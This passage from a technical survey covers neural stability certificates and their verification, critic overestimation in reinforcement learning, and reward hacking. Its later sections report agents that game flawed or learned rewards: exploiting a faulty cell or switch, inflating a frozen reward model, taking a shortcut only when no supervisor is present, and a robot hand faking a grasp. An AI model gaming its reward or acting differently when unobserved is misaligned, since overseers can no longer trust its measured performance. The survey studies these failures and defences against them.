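On a simulated pendulum, over ten random seeds, the method learned faster than four alternatives, including those by Han and colleagues and by Chang and Gao. Its function also had the fewest violations along the plotted trajectories, though not zero. On a simulated quadrotor, a version that trains on fresh data reached about the same reward as POLYC in fewer steps.

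Gill and Constantiescu write that this loss provides a stability certificate if it converges to zero, but they also point out that it cannot reach zero, because L cannot fall any further at the goal. They suggest checking stability with μ set to zero, but this doesn't work either, because a function that equals zero everywhere has zero loss and certifies nothing. A valid check would have to cover all the Lyapunov conditions at every state, not only those in the data. In their limitations section, they write that the method "currently lacks theoretical support", which is more accurate than the abstract's promise of a "stability certificate".

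Penalizing violations has another weakness: the function can learn to fall along trajectories that are not approaching the goal. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by labelling states in short sequences according to whether the system has approached the goal fast enough. With the paper's settings, a state ten steps after the first must be at most about 63% as far from the goal. Training penalizes the function for falling too little when a state meets this threshold, and for falling as much as if the state had met it when it has not.

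Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two standard algorithms, POLYC, and Han and colleagues' method on six simulated tasks, testing the best of five trained policies from 100 starting states. On a quadrotor tracking task, only their method always came within 0.01 of the target. On an easier task, a controlled oscillator, all five methods always succeeded, but theirs took 59 steps on average, compared with 169 for Han and colleagues' method. They acknowledge that their neural certificates lack strict formal guarantees.

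Requiring a decrease over several steps can also make a valid certificate easier to find. Long and colleagues allow the function to rise temporarily, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its current value, with weights that average at least 1. In the earlier example, where x becomes 2x + u, the system converges for discount factors above 1/3. A one-step test based on the value function confirms stability only above 0.81, and a two-step test confirms it above 0.62. This relaxation is sound when the condition holds at every state, but a penalty based on it, like any other, checks only sampled states and can miss violations between them.

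### Giving up certification for scale

McCutcheon, Gharesifard and Fallah (2025), in *Neural Lyapunov Function Approximation with Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly gave up strong certification so that their method could handle larger systems. They reward the policy for visiting states where the Lyapunov function does not decrease, which is usually penalized, and then train the function on those states. A learned model of the dynamics predicts the next state under the current policy, so old data remain useful.

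They measured the share of 5,000 sampled states at which the function falls, for a robot arm reaching task with 16 state variables and an inverted pendulum with four.

| What the policy was trained to maximize | Robot arm | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and violations, weighted equally | 88.87% | 85.60% |
| Violations only | 85.55% | 76.20% |
| Task reward with a penalty for violations, as in POLYC | 76.75% | 70.84% |
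| Task reward only | 79.88% | 60.92% |

Seeking out violations improved coverage in both tasks, probably because policies that go straight to the goal provide little data about other states. But the share is a poor measure of task success. In the robot arm task, training without the task reward gave a higher share than training on the task reward alone, which McCutcheon and colleagues describe as efficient at solving the task.

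They call this share the region of attraction, a term that normally means a set of states from which the system is sure to reach the goal. In the best result for the robot arm, the function failed to fall at about 11% of the samples, and a path that starts at a state where the function falls may lead to one where it doesn't. The check also relies on the learned model to predict whether the function falls, so the model's errors can hide violations. Even if the model were exact and all 5,000 states passed, a random sample of that size could not rule out violations in up to 0.06% of the region with 95% confidence, and the policy might steer the system into that part.

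Even with a valid theorem, approximate calculations can leave stability unproven. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) applies such a theorem to a cart-pole controller that uses a learned, simplified description of the system. According to a footnote, the relevant sets were computed approximately, so the demonstration did not rigorously verify stability. It shows how the theorem would apply if its conditions were formally verified.

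## Computer verification of learned certificates

A Lyapunov penalty in the loss acts only on sampled states, so violations can remain between the samples. Some programs can prove that a learned function meets its conditions at every state in a region. Researchers usually combine such a program, called the *verifier*, with a *learner* that trains the function. The two run in a loop known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

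### The loop

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, run the loop for systems whose controller is already fixed:

1. The learner samples states in a box around the goal. It trains a neural network V to be zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falling as the system moves.
2. The verifier searches the entire box for states where a condition fails.
3. If it finds any, these counterexamples join the training data. Where V fails to fall, a local search first looks for the worst violation nearby. The learner then trains again.
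4. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the loop ends with a certificate. The loop can also run out of time, which leaves open whether the system is stable.

In an early round for a robot arm with two joints, the verifier found 545 counterexamples. In a late round it found one.

Whether the loop must end depends on the learner. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) guarantees an answer after finitely many rounds, because its learner chooses from a restricted family of functions and can establish when none of them works. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses neural networks as candidates and warns that the loop may need unreasonably many rounds, or infinitely many. Candidates can come from any source, since the proof doesn't depend on how the learner found them. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language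 models propose certificates, and a solver and the proof checker Lean verify them.

### Why the loop removes errors

The search for counterexamples is an optimization. It looks for the state with the largest violation, much as a policy looks for the state with the highest score, and both searches tend to find places where the learned function is wrong. Training rewards a policy for returning to an overrated state, whereas the learner trains to remove each violation the verifier finds, and the loop can't succeed while any violation remains.

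A quantity can be a safe optimization target if it is a proven bound. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained policies on *reachable sets*, which are boxes guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in after each step. The boxes may be too large but never too small, whatever the policy, so training can't produce a false proof that the system avoids an obstacle. The loss included a term that rewarded small boxes. Two policies for a simulated vehicle behaved almost identically, but the one trained with more weight on this term had much smaller boxes, which made its behaviour easier to verify.

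Optimization can still exploit whatever the proof leaves out. For example, a learner can satisfy every Lyapunov condition by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. When Yarbrough and colleagues applied the method from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) to the robot arm, two runs certified only an infinitesimal region. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) counters this with a loss term that pushes the region to cover chosen states.

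The verifier can also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the code for *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) skipped parts of the region for an aircraft model with six state variables. The corrected code failed to certify that model.

### How verifiers work and what they cost

Suppose the state is a single number x, a controller halves it at every step, and V(x) = x². V then changes by x²/4 − x² per step. A simple verifier bounds each term separately over an interval. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at most 0.25 and the second is at least 0.25, so the upper bound on the change is 0, which doesn't prove that V decreases. Splitting the interval at 0.75 gives upper bounds of about −0.11 and −0.31 on the two halves, which proves that V decreases over the whole interval. This method is called *branch and bound*.

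Splitting doesn't help at the goal. Between 0 and 0.1, the first term could be as high as 0.0025 and the second as low as 0. The same problem recurs in any interval that starts at zero, however short. Many tools therefore leave out a small area around the goal. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states within 10⁻⁶ of it, and they put the exclusion in Li and colleagues' method at about 0.1 after rescaling. Li and colleagues prove that if V falls everywhere between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and no path can leave through the edge of the box, then every path that starts below c₂ enters the set where V is at most c₁ and stays there.

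Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle the curved functions in the network and the dynamics.

**Satisfiability solvers** search for values that meet a list of constraints, such as "x is in the region and V does not fall". If no such values exist, V falls everywhere in the region. According to *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023), the solver Z3 is exact but handles only polynomials. The solver dReal handles other functions, but its allowance for numerical error can produce counterexamples close to the goal. In Li and colleagues' tests on systems with two state variables, dReal took between 114 seconds and almost 11 hours.

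Mixed-integer programs use a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each neuron is on or off, which leaves a linear problem for each combination. Yang and colleagues report that this approach handles larger systems than satisfiability solvers do, but that the dynamics must first be approximated by piecewise linear functions. The number of combinations can double with each added neuron.

**Bound propagation** carries upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and took under four seconds on the same two-variable systems that Li and colleagues tested with dReal. The bounds loosen when many uncertain quantities are multiplied together, as happens in continuous time, where the rate of change of V is its gradient times the system's velocity.

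**Grids with Lipschitz bounds**, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used for a pendulum, rely on a limit on how fast the functions can change between grid points. In a comparison in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), a method of this kind needed a million samples for two state variables, did not converge within 12 hours for three, and ran out of memory for 50.

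Hyperlyve reduces the work by using the fact that the learned function V is linear on each of many small regions. This is because V is a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The lowest value of V on each region is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each region, so only the system's dynamics remain nonlinear. Hyperlyve checked the finished robot-arm certificate in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, applied to the whole box at once, reached the one-hour limit.

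Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking such functions is co-NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can check them quickly in every case.

### From simple controllers to quadrotors

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used a satisfiability solver both to find counterexamples and to prove the result. Li and colleagues write that its controller did not necessarily hold the system still at the goal, which invalidates the convergence guarantee. Yang and colleagues report that the method was also limited to simple controllers and struggled beyond two state variables, and that in 2021 Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programs to verify neural controllers for larger systems, though with approximate dynamics.

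Both methods ran a slow verifier in every round. Yang and colleagues instead find counterexamples by gradient search, which starts from sampled states and moves them towards larger violations. This is fast but can miss violations, so they check the result with α,β-CROWN after training. A missed violation may require another round of training, but it can't produce a false certificate.

They also changed the condition itself. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box, including areas from which the system might escape. Yang and colleagues require only that every state x in the box satisfies one of two conditions:

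- V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.
- V(x) is at least ρ, which places x outside the certified region.

In one example, the state moves 10% closer to the centre of a square at every step. If V is the squared distance from the centre, the earlier approach certifies only the largest circle that fits in the square, which covers 79% of the square's area. The new condition certifies the whole square.

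On a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the gradient search always found violations of the old condition, so verification was impossible. With the new condition, verification succeeded in 1.1 hours. Verifying a pendulum took 33 seconds. A quadrotor that had to estimate its state from six lidar rays took 8.9 hours, because the proof also had to cover the estimation errors.

The *reach-avoid supermartingales* of Žikelić and colleagues (2023) certify that a random system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. They are more informative than certificates that apply only to success with probability 1. Each is a function W that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. Wherever W is below 1/(1 − p) and the goal has not been reached, its expected value must fall by at least some fixed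 ε.

For p = 0.9, W starts at 1 or less and is at least 10 at every unsafe state. Because its average can't rise, the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 0.1. W also falls steadily on average, so the system can't wander forever and reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.9. Checking this is harder than checking a Lyapunov function, because the verifier must bound an average over the random noise at every state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) produced certificates that hold over the whole region for random systems in continuous time, but only for up to five state variables.

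### Turning a critic into a certificate

Long and colleagues tried to certify policies that standard reinforcement learning had already trained. Their candidate function starts from the critic:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²

Here J is the critic's estimate of future cost, φ is a second neural network that learns a correction, and β is a small positive number. By construction, V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so only its decrease needs checking.

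Only a weighted average of V over the next M steps has to be lower than its current value. For example, with weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V may double in the next step if it then falls to 0.6 of its original value, because (0.4 × 2 + 1.6 × 0.6)/2 = 0.88. In the earlier scalar example, weights of 1.54 and 0.46 lower the bound on the discount factor from 0.81 to 0.62, and using more steps brings it closer to the true threshold. These bounds follow from a theorem about linear systems.

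For the neural policies, Long and colleagues checked the condition only on samples. They tested policies from three algorithms on a pendulum that has to swing up (M = 15) and policies from two of these on a cart-pole (M = 20). A policy from the third had failed to stabilize the cart-pole from some starting states. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. With 95% confidence, this limits violations to about 0.03% and 0.0003% of the sampled regions, but it doesn't rule them out. The abstract's statement that the method "successfully certifies the stability" of these policies is therefore too strong.

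Formal proofs exist only for small controllers that Long and colleagues trained together with the certificate, using fixed weights. The controllers had layers of eight neurons, and α,β-CROWN checked them after training. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
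| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Looking three steps ahead doubled the region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only 10% for the quadrotor, where it still covered about 4% of the box. Verification also took longer, because the bounds had to cover several successive states.

### Scale in 2025 and 2026

The size of system that a verifier can handle depends heavily on the system's structure and on what the proof has to establish.

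| System | State variables | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | 21 hours | Proof that the system reaches a small set around the goal |
| Planar quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 6 | 58 hours | Proof that the system stays within a set |
| Robot arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | 53 minutes | Proof that V falls throughout a box, except very near the goal |
| Epidemic model (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | 77 seconds | The same |
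| Oscillator network (Alavi and colleagues) | 13,659 | 13 minutes | Proof of safety only |

The networks are small. The robot arm's certificate has three layers of 14 neurons, and its controller has four layers of 64. The epidemic model's certificate has three layers of eight. The epidemic model has more variables than the arm but simpler dynamics, and its certificate divides the box into 107 flat regions, compared with 3,010 for the arm's.

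Alavi and colleagues scale to systems with thousands of variables by assuming that the system is *monotone*, meaning that a higher state or input never leads to a lower next state. In a traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars later. The verifier then checks only the highest and lowest corners of each cell. The largest example took 13,666 simulator queries. The certificate proves that quantities such as traffic density stay below a limit, but it does not prove that the system reaches a goal. Contact tasks are unlikely to be monotone, since pressing harder on a peg may seat it or jam it.

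When formal proof isn't feasible, researchers rely on tests. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million paths of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and all converged, but a gradient search could often find violations of the Lyapunov condition. In an experiment on the cart-pole, every sampled path converged in all runs after only the first stage of training, yet every run failed both the gradient search and the formal check. The function was therefore not a certificate, although the controller may have worked. After the full training, all runs passed all three tests.

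*SCORE* (2026) gives statistical certification for a system with 500 variables, while neural certificates with satisfiability solvers handled versions of the same system with at most two. But the system is linear, so standard matrix calculations could establish its stability.

### The gap between model and machine

A successful check proves a statement about equations, within a region, for a goal defined as a set of states. Any of these restrictions can leave the result an engineer wants unproven.

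The certified region may be smaller than the box the verifier checked. Hyperlyve's robot-arm box allows each joint to move 22.5 degrees in either direction. Its tests establish that V is positive and decreases inside the box, but not that the arm stays there. If the arm can leave, the guarantee of convergence covers only an invariant set inside the box.

Writing the goal as a set of states is easy for a hovering quadrotor and possible for a peg, which must be at a certain depth and angle, but much harder for folding a shirt neatly. The system must also measure or estimate the relevant states. Yang and colleagues handle idealized lidar readings, with uncertainty only about the starting state, and leave camera images to future work, so their method can't yet certify a robot that inserts a peg by sight.

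The equations are approximate. For example, Long and colleagues verified models that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, with a simple formula for the motion during each step. Alavi and colleagues can work without knowing the equations, but only if their simulator gives correct answers.

A small modelling error can matter near the goal. Suppose V is a peg's distance from its final position and the proof guarantees that V falls by 1% per step. If the real peg can end each step 0.1 millimetres from its modelled position, V is certain to fall only while it is above 0.1/0.01 = 10 millimetres. If the certified region is large enough, the proof then guarantees that the peg gets within about 10 millimetres of its final position, but not that it goes in. With a guaranteed fall of 50% per step, that distance would be 0.2 millimetres.

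Some methods include such errors in the proof. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows any disturbance up to a limit that depends on the state, but the computation needed for verification still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) allows for modelling error in groups of robots and vehicles, and reuses certificates between systems with the same structure. An engineer still has to measure the error on the real machine, and the guarantee fails if friction, wear or an unexpected contact pushes the error above the assumed limit.

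## Experiments on policies that exploit learned critics

Critics that guide the choice of actions estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Training makes the policy choose actions with high estimates more often, so it also favours actions that the critic overrates. In Q-learning, errors spread by a second route, because the critic learns from its own estimates. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning adjusts Q(s, a) towards the target

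r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where max picks the highest estimate among the next actions a′.

Suppose a robot holding a peg can make five small movements from s′, each truly worth 0.80. The critic's estimates are 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.87. Their average is correct, but the update uses the highest, 0.87. With γ = 0.99 and no reward on this step, the target is 0.861 instead of 0.792. Noise alone has raised the target by 0.069, and later updates can pass this error back to earlier states.

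### Measuring the overestimate

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the average size of this effect. If n actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the error is 0.066. If it occurs at each of 100 successive steps, the discounted errors add up to about 4.2, even if no true value exceeds 1.

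Thrun and Schwartz then simulated a robot that earned 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. One type of neural network often overestimated values by 10 or more. Even their most successful learning method failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98. A discount factor close to 1 passes on more of each error. It also shrinks the true difference in value between neighbouring states, so less noise can put them in the wrong order. In their worst-case analysis, a robot with five actions and a 60-step path needs a critic with errors below 0.0094.

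Q-learning can keep overestimating the value of actions even after many updates. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested it on roulette, where the agent could place one of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. With learning rates that shrank more slowly, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64, so in both cases an agent that followed them would keep betting instead of walking away.

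This learner was a list of 171 numbers, with no model of its designers and no ability to plan. A policy can therefore exploit a critic without strategic intent, just by taking the highest of several noisy estimates.

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, trains two critics on different experiences. One critic selects the next action and the other supplies its value, so a chance error in the first no longer raises the target directly. In roulette, the estimates approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning's did. The method can underestimate values because the first critic may not select the best action. In a small grid task, its value estimates were about as inaccurate as Q-learning's but its policies were clearly better, so the direction of a critic's errors can matter as much as their size.

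Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found the same bias in methods that train a separate policy network to raise the critic's estimate. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the policy's actual average return over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high for both simulated robots, a hopper and a walker.

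Another of their tests separated the critic's errors from the policy's use of them. When the policy was held fixed, the critic's estimates converged whether its training targets changed quickly or slowly. When the policy kept learning from the critic, quickly changing targets made the estimates diverge. The policy moves towards overrated actions, and the critic then learns from targets that include the inflated values of those actions.

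The TD3 algorithm trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target. This can cause underestimates, but the policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors spread less than overestimates do. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

| Simulated robot | Smaller of two estimates | Without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
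| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Overestimation and underestimation both remain problems. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) aims to reduce the underestimation this step causes, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

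If a critic overestimates an action's value, an agent that can interact with its environment can try the action. It earns less than the critic predicted, and training lowers the estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions for itself. If the policy prefers an action that is missing from the data, the critic's estimate for it comes entirely from generalization, and the dataset contains no outcome that could correct it.

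A critic's overestimates of unrecorded actions can grow without limit. Suppose a robot hovers over a socket and never earns a reward, so the true value is 0, but the critic's initial estimate is 1. If the policy takes only recorded actions, each update multiplies the estimate by 0.99, and after 100 updates it has fallen to 0.37. Now suppose the critic's estimate for some unrecorded action is always 5% higher than for the recorded one. The policy chooses the unrecorded action, so each update multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395, and after 100 updates it has grown to about 48.

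Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard agent on three million-step datasets from the simulated hopper without letting it choose any of the actions. One dataset came from an agent that had explored with a lot of random noise, and another came from a trained expert. The third came from an agent that was training at the same time on the same growing dataset. In all three cases, the agent that chose no actions did much worse than the one that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

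The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried it and the result entered the dataset, whereas the other agent's errors never led to new data. The gap between the two agents appeared in every run, though there were only five.

The expert's data didn't prevent the problem, because the agent soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken. Expert data contain few mistakes, so a critic can learn little from them about the consequences of mistakes. On two simpler tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, 5,000 random steps covered the possibilities well enough for the same algorithm to succeed. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported a similar failure on Atari games, where existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

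Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains another network to generate actions similar to the recorded ones. The agent makes small adjustments to these actions and chooses the highest-rated one. BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task of the main experiments. When the researchers allowed larger adjustments on the expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable, which supports their explanation of the failure.

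### Pessimistic critics and their cost

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the critic's estimates instead of restricting the actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds this term to the critic's loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

In a single exact update, the term lowers an action's estimate by α(p/d − 1), where p is the action's probability under the policy and d is its share of the data. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls by 0.8 for an action that the policy chooses 90% of the time but that makes up only 10% of the data. The average reduction over the policy's choices is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy's action probabilities and those in the data. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect proxies includes a similar divergence.

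Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the critic's estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value, so optimizing the policy against the critic can't push the estimate above that value. The basic proof assumes, though, that the data include every action at each recorded state and that the critic can represent any set of values exactly. The α required also depends on the amount of data. In tests on three tasks, CQL's estimates stayed below the true returns, while other methods, including one that took the smallest estimate from several critics, tended to overestimate.

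The table gives normalized scores for a simulated walker, averaged over four runs.

| Source of the data | Standard actor-critic | Copying the recorded actions | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 |
| Policy of medium skill | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| Expert and random policies mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| Random policy | 4.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 |

Pessimism can penalize good actions, because the penalty depends on how rare an action is and not on whether it is bad. With α = 0.1, a policy that always chose an action found in 1% of the data would have its estimate lowered by 9.9, even if the action were an expert's best move. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, on mixtures of expert and random data for the walker and the half-cheetah, CQL did worse as the random share rose.

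### When the observed reward is wrong

Fresh experience only partly fixes the problem, as the roulette values show, and it works only where the agent observes the true reward. If the observed reward is flawed, trying an exploit confirms the critic's high estimate of its value.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies seven simulated tasks in which agents can collect false rewards. In one, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of +5 each time the agent steps on it, and collecting this reward repeatedly moves the box down. In another, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. In a third, a robot arm can get +50 by keeping its tip in a small hidden region for 15 time steps. Standard agents learned to pursue the false rewards.

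Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) decides whether an agent may learn from each new *transition*, a record of one state, action, reward and next state:

1. If the reward is close to the prediction of a learned reward model, the transition enters the training data.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with the new transition and one without it. In the grid tasks, this takes between 500 and 7,500 training steps.
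3. It runs both resulting policies and estimates their returns with the agent's current reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It admits the transition only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The forecast has to be long because a policy changes noticeably only after the critic has begun to assign the new behaviour a high value. A check that relies on the same critic and reward model is too late by then. A version that compared the policies before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent exploitation.

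In all seven tasks, with ten runs each, MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual on the three robot tasks. The researchers also considered a penalty for departing from the states and actions of the pretrained policy, similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. In the task with rocks, no penalty strength in any run ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both the pretrained policy and the exploiting one, because a penalty strong enough to discourage the exploit also discouraged legitimate improvement.

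MCVL depends on an initial dataset without exploitation. For the grid tasks, this data came from versions of the environment that lacked the exploit. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the false reward. In the box task, MCVL without pretraining on this data did no better than the standard agent.

Much of the benefit may come from these clean data rather than from the check. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after pretraining and removed the check, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In another task, where a shortcut reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, true performance collapsed without the check. In the remaining task, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and MCVL succeeded only because its check used a simulator that tracked the real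 tomatoes.

Policies could exploit the frozen reward model itself. In one run with the simulated ant, the policy drove the predicted return far above any achievable return while true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues proved that if the estimated returns of both copies are within ε of their true values, admitting a transition lowers the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε, compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up, and nothing guarantees that ε is small. Detection became less reliable when the number of supervisors on screen changed from one to ten, even though this did not affect the task. The check also fails if the reward model has already learned to reward the exploit. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If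 the initial data taught the reward model that boosts are valuable, MCVL would not reject this behaviour.

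## Experiments on reward models trained from preferences

Opryshko and colleagues could check their agents against a true reward built into each simulated task. There is no such reward for a helpful answer or a good summary, but people can usually say which of two responses they prefer. Chatbot developers therefore train reward models on these choices.

### From choices to scores

A preference reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

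P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points raises this to 88%. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons between ordinary answers provide little evidence about how an extraordinary one should score.

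*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the network learned to assign each moment a reward so that the total over a clip predicted their choices. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most tasks. The researchers kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model as the policy improved. When they didn't, an agent playing Pong, a table-tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

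*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure for language models. People compare pairs of summaries, a network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise the network's score. Best-of-N sampling can replace reinforcement learning.

### Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment

Tracking quality throughout optimization would require very many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a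 language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern is called *overoptimization*. Two simple curves fit the average gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, and R is measured from the starting policy's average. The coefficient α describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly that gain falls as the distance grows. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The curve for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

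For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen for illustration, the predicted gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95.

| N | Distance d | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

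The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before testing it up to N = 60,000. It still predicted the gold scores well, which makes it more credible than a formula fitted to all the data afterward.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

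Independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Heavy-tailed errors, which Kwa and colleagues analysed, are another possible cause.

Larger proxy reward models reached higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted every size, while β shrank steadily as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

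A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy but didn't raise the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

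### Gold scores and human judgement

With 30,000 candidates for the riddle, the proxy selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is also a learned reward model and makes errors. The experiment shows that optimizing an imperfect copy of a reward model can lower the score from the original, and its setup lets researchers easily compare many conditions. It can't show how far a developer can optimize before people start to find the answers worse.

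The method also leaves out cases where the human choices are mistaken. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on such choices would reward the same behavior. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, the gold score can keep rising while real quality falls, so the method may understate the problem.

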